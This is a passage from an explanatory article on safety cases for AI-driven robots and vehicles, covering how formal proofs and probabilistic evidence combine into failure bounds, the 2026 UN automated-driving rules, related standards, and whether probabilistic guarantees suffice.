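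One of their case studies combines the methods. An underwater robot based on the low-cost BlueROV follows pipes and cables, using neural networks to interpret sonar images. The team verified those networks and parts of the closed loop, tested its models in simulation and added a runtime monitor. It also calculated reachable sets during operation, to account for currents and other conditions that engineers cannot know in advance.

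### How a proof enters the safety case

A safety case begins with a claim, such as "the robot hits a shelf on fewer than one trip in 10,000". An argument divides this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. The underwater project drew its argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard type of diagram for such arguments.

A proof supports one of the smaller claims, and each of its assumptions becomes another claim that needs evidence. Suppose a proof shows that the warehouse robot stays clear of shelves if lidar errors are below 5 cm and the brakes deliver at least 1 m/s². The safety case must then show that the lidar and brakes meet these limits. Farrell and colleagues describe this as linking the guarantees of one component to the assumptions of the next. The racing car's proof assumed that no surface deflects lidar rays, but it had no such link for that assumption.

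The smaller claims can also be combined into a number:

P(failure) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(trip outside the proof) × P(failure on such a trip).

Suppose the proof covers 90% of the robot's trips, and its only uncertain assumption is the braking. Older robots with the same wheels and brakes have made 150,000 trips on the same floors and always braked well enough, so the assumption fails on at most 2 trips in 100,000. The team simulates 6,000 trips from the remaining 10% without a failure, which gives a bound of 5 in 10,000 for those trips. The total is at most

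0.00002 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00007,

or 7 in 100,000, which meets the target. Each of the two bounds has a confidence of 95%, so they hold together with a confidence of at least 90%.

Without the proof, the team would need about 43,000 failure-free simulated trips to reach the same bound. The braking records remain valid after retraining, so each new version needs only a new proof and 6,000 simulated trips. The reduction depends on how many of the robot's trips the proof covers. If it covered only 10%, the team would need about 54,000 simulated trips, more than without any proof, because the team would still have to allow for the braking assumption.

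Different kinds of evidence must also concern the same property if they are used to support the same claim. The racing car's hardware trials used a looser standard than its proof, so citing both for one claim in a safety case would be misleading. Farrell and colleagues consider the general problem of combining such evidence unsolved. Their roadmap places templates for evidence within ten years, reusable patterns for safety cases within ten to twenty, and broad acceptance by regulators after that.

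### What the rules ask for

Governments approved two versions of international rules for automated driving in June 2026, and the rules are about to take effect. UN News (2026) reports that they require manufacturers to have audited safety management throughout a system's life and to show that their simulators are credible. *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* (CTV News) reports that all major car markets backed the rules, including the United States, China and the European Union.

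One version, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a treaty under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The other version belongs to a separate treaty that includes the United States. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, its members are expected to begin adopting such rules into national law, in part or in full, but can decline if they give a reason. (NHTSA is the American road safety agency.)

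The safety case is central to both. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold. A co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained, in a meeting record reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

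The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Official summaries do not mention formal proof as a requirement, although a manufacturer could presumably include one in its safety case.

The rules include a coverage requirement, where coverage means how fully the tests represent the situations a vehicle will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes paragraphs that require a manufacturer to choose its own metrics and targets and explain why they provide "reasonable coverage" of the operating conditions. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading. But the practitioners at the car company asked how to set such targets, and they found no settled answer in the research they reviewed.

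The rules may soon change for learned policies. In October 2026, Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because investigators may be unable to determine why such a system caused an accident. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's internal processes, including how it controls changes, so that updated models would not need a new approval. This would make updates faster, but authorities would depend on the company to repeat its checks after every retraining.

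Some jurisdictions also have their own rules. The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). China published a mandatory standard in July 2026 that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and may add chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods.

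Industry standards help teams build the safety case. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any part failing, such as when a perception network misses a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. Industrial robots fall under machinery law, such as the EU's Machinery Regulation, and their main safety standard is ISO 10218.

### Is a probability enough?

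König and colleagues argue that no probabilistic guarantee is sufficient for reinforcement learning in safety-critical uses, and that the deployed policy must be formally verified. *Towards Provable Probabilistic Safety for Scalable Embodied AI Systems* (2025) argues for probabilistic guarantees instead.

One good reason to insist on proof is that failure estimates are least reliable for the rarest situations, whereas a proof covers every situation within its assumptions, however rare. Another is that even a low failure rate can produce frequent failures in a large fleet. A fleet that makes a million trips a day and fails on one in a million has about one failure a day.

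An average failure rate can also hide a danger concentrated in one place. Suppose a fleet fails on one trip in a million, and every failure happens at a junction that only one trip in 10,000 passes through. The failure rate at that junction is one in 100, so the average understates the risk to people who live nearby. Formal verification that covered the junction would have either ruled out the failures or exposed them.

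The case for probabilities is that no policy can rule out every collision on a public road, because another driver can always swerve into the car's path. A proof therefore has to assume that other road users behave within certain limits. These assumptions hold only most of the time, so the conclusion about the real road is still a probability. Farrell and colleagues also hold that nobody can guarantee absolute safety in an unpredictable environment. The UN rules require evidence that a system "poses no unreasonable risk", which is also a standard of acceptable risk rather than certainty.

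Requiring proof of safety could also lead to more deaths. If a driving policy were too large to verify but crashed half as often as human drivers, keeping it off the road would cause more crashes than it prevented. The standard is hard to meet even for toy problems. König and colleagues did not obtain a full 200-step proof for any of their CartPole policies, so by their own criterion none would be ready for use if balancing the pole were safety-critical.

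When a team knows the limits of a situation better than its frequencies, a proof is more trustworthy than an estimate, and it is reasonable to demand a proof. For example, tyres and brakes limit how hard the car ahead can slow down, but nobody knows exactly how often drivers brake that hard. An estimate is more trustworthy for the appearance of pedestrians, because no one can write down the limits of what a person might wear or carry, but a team can record how often its perception system misses someone.
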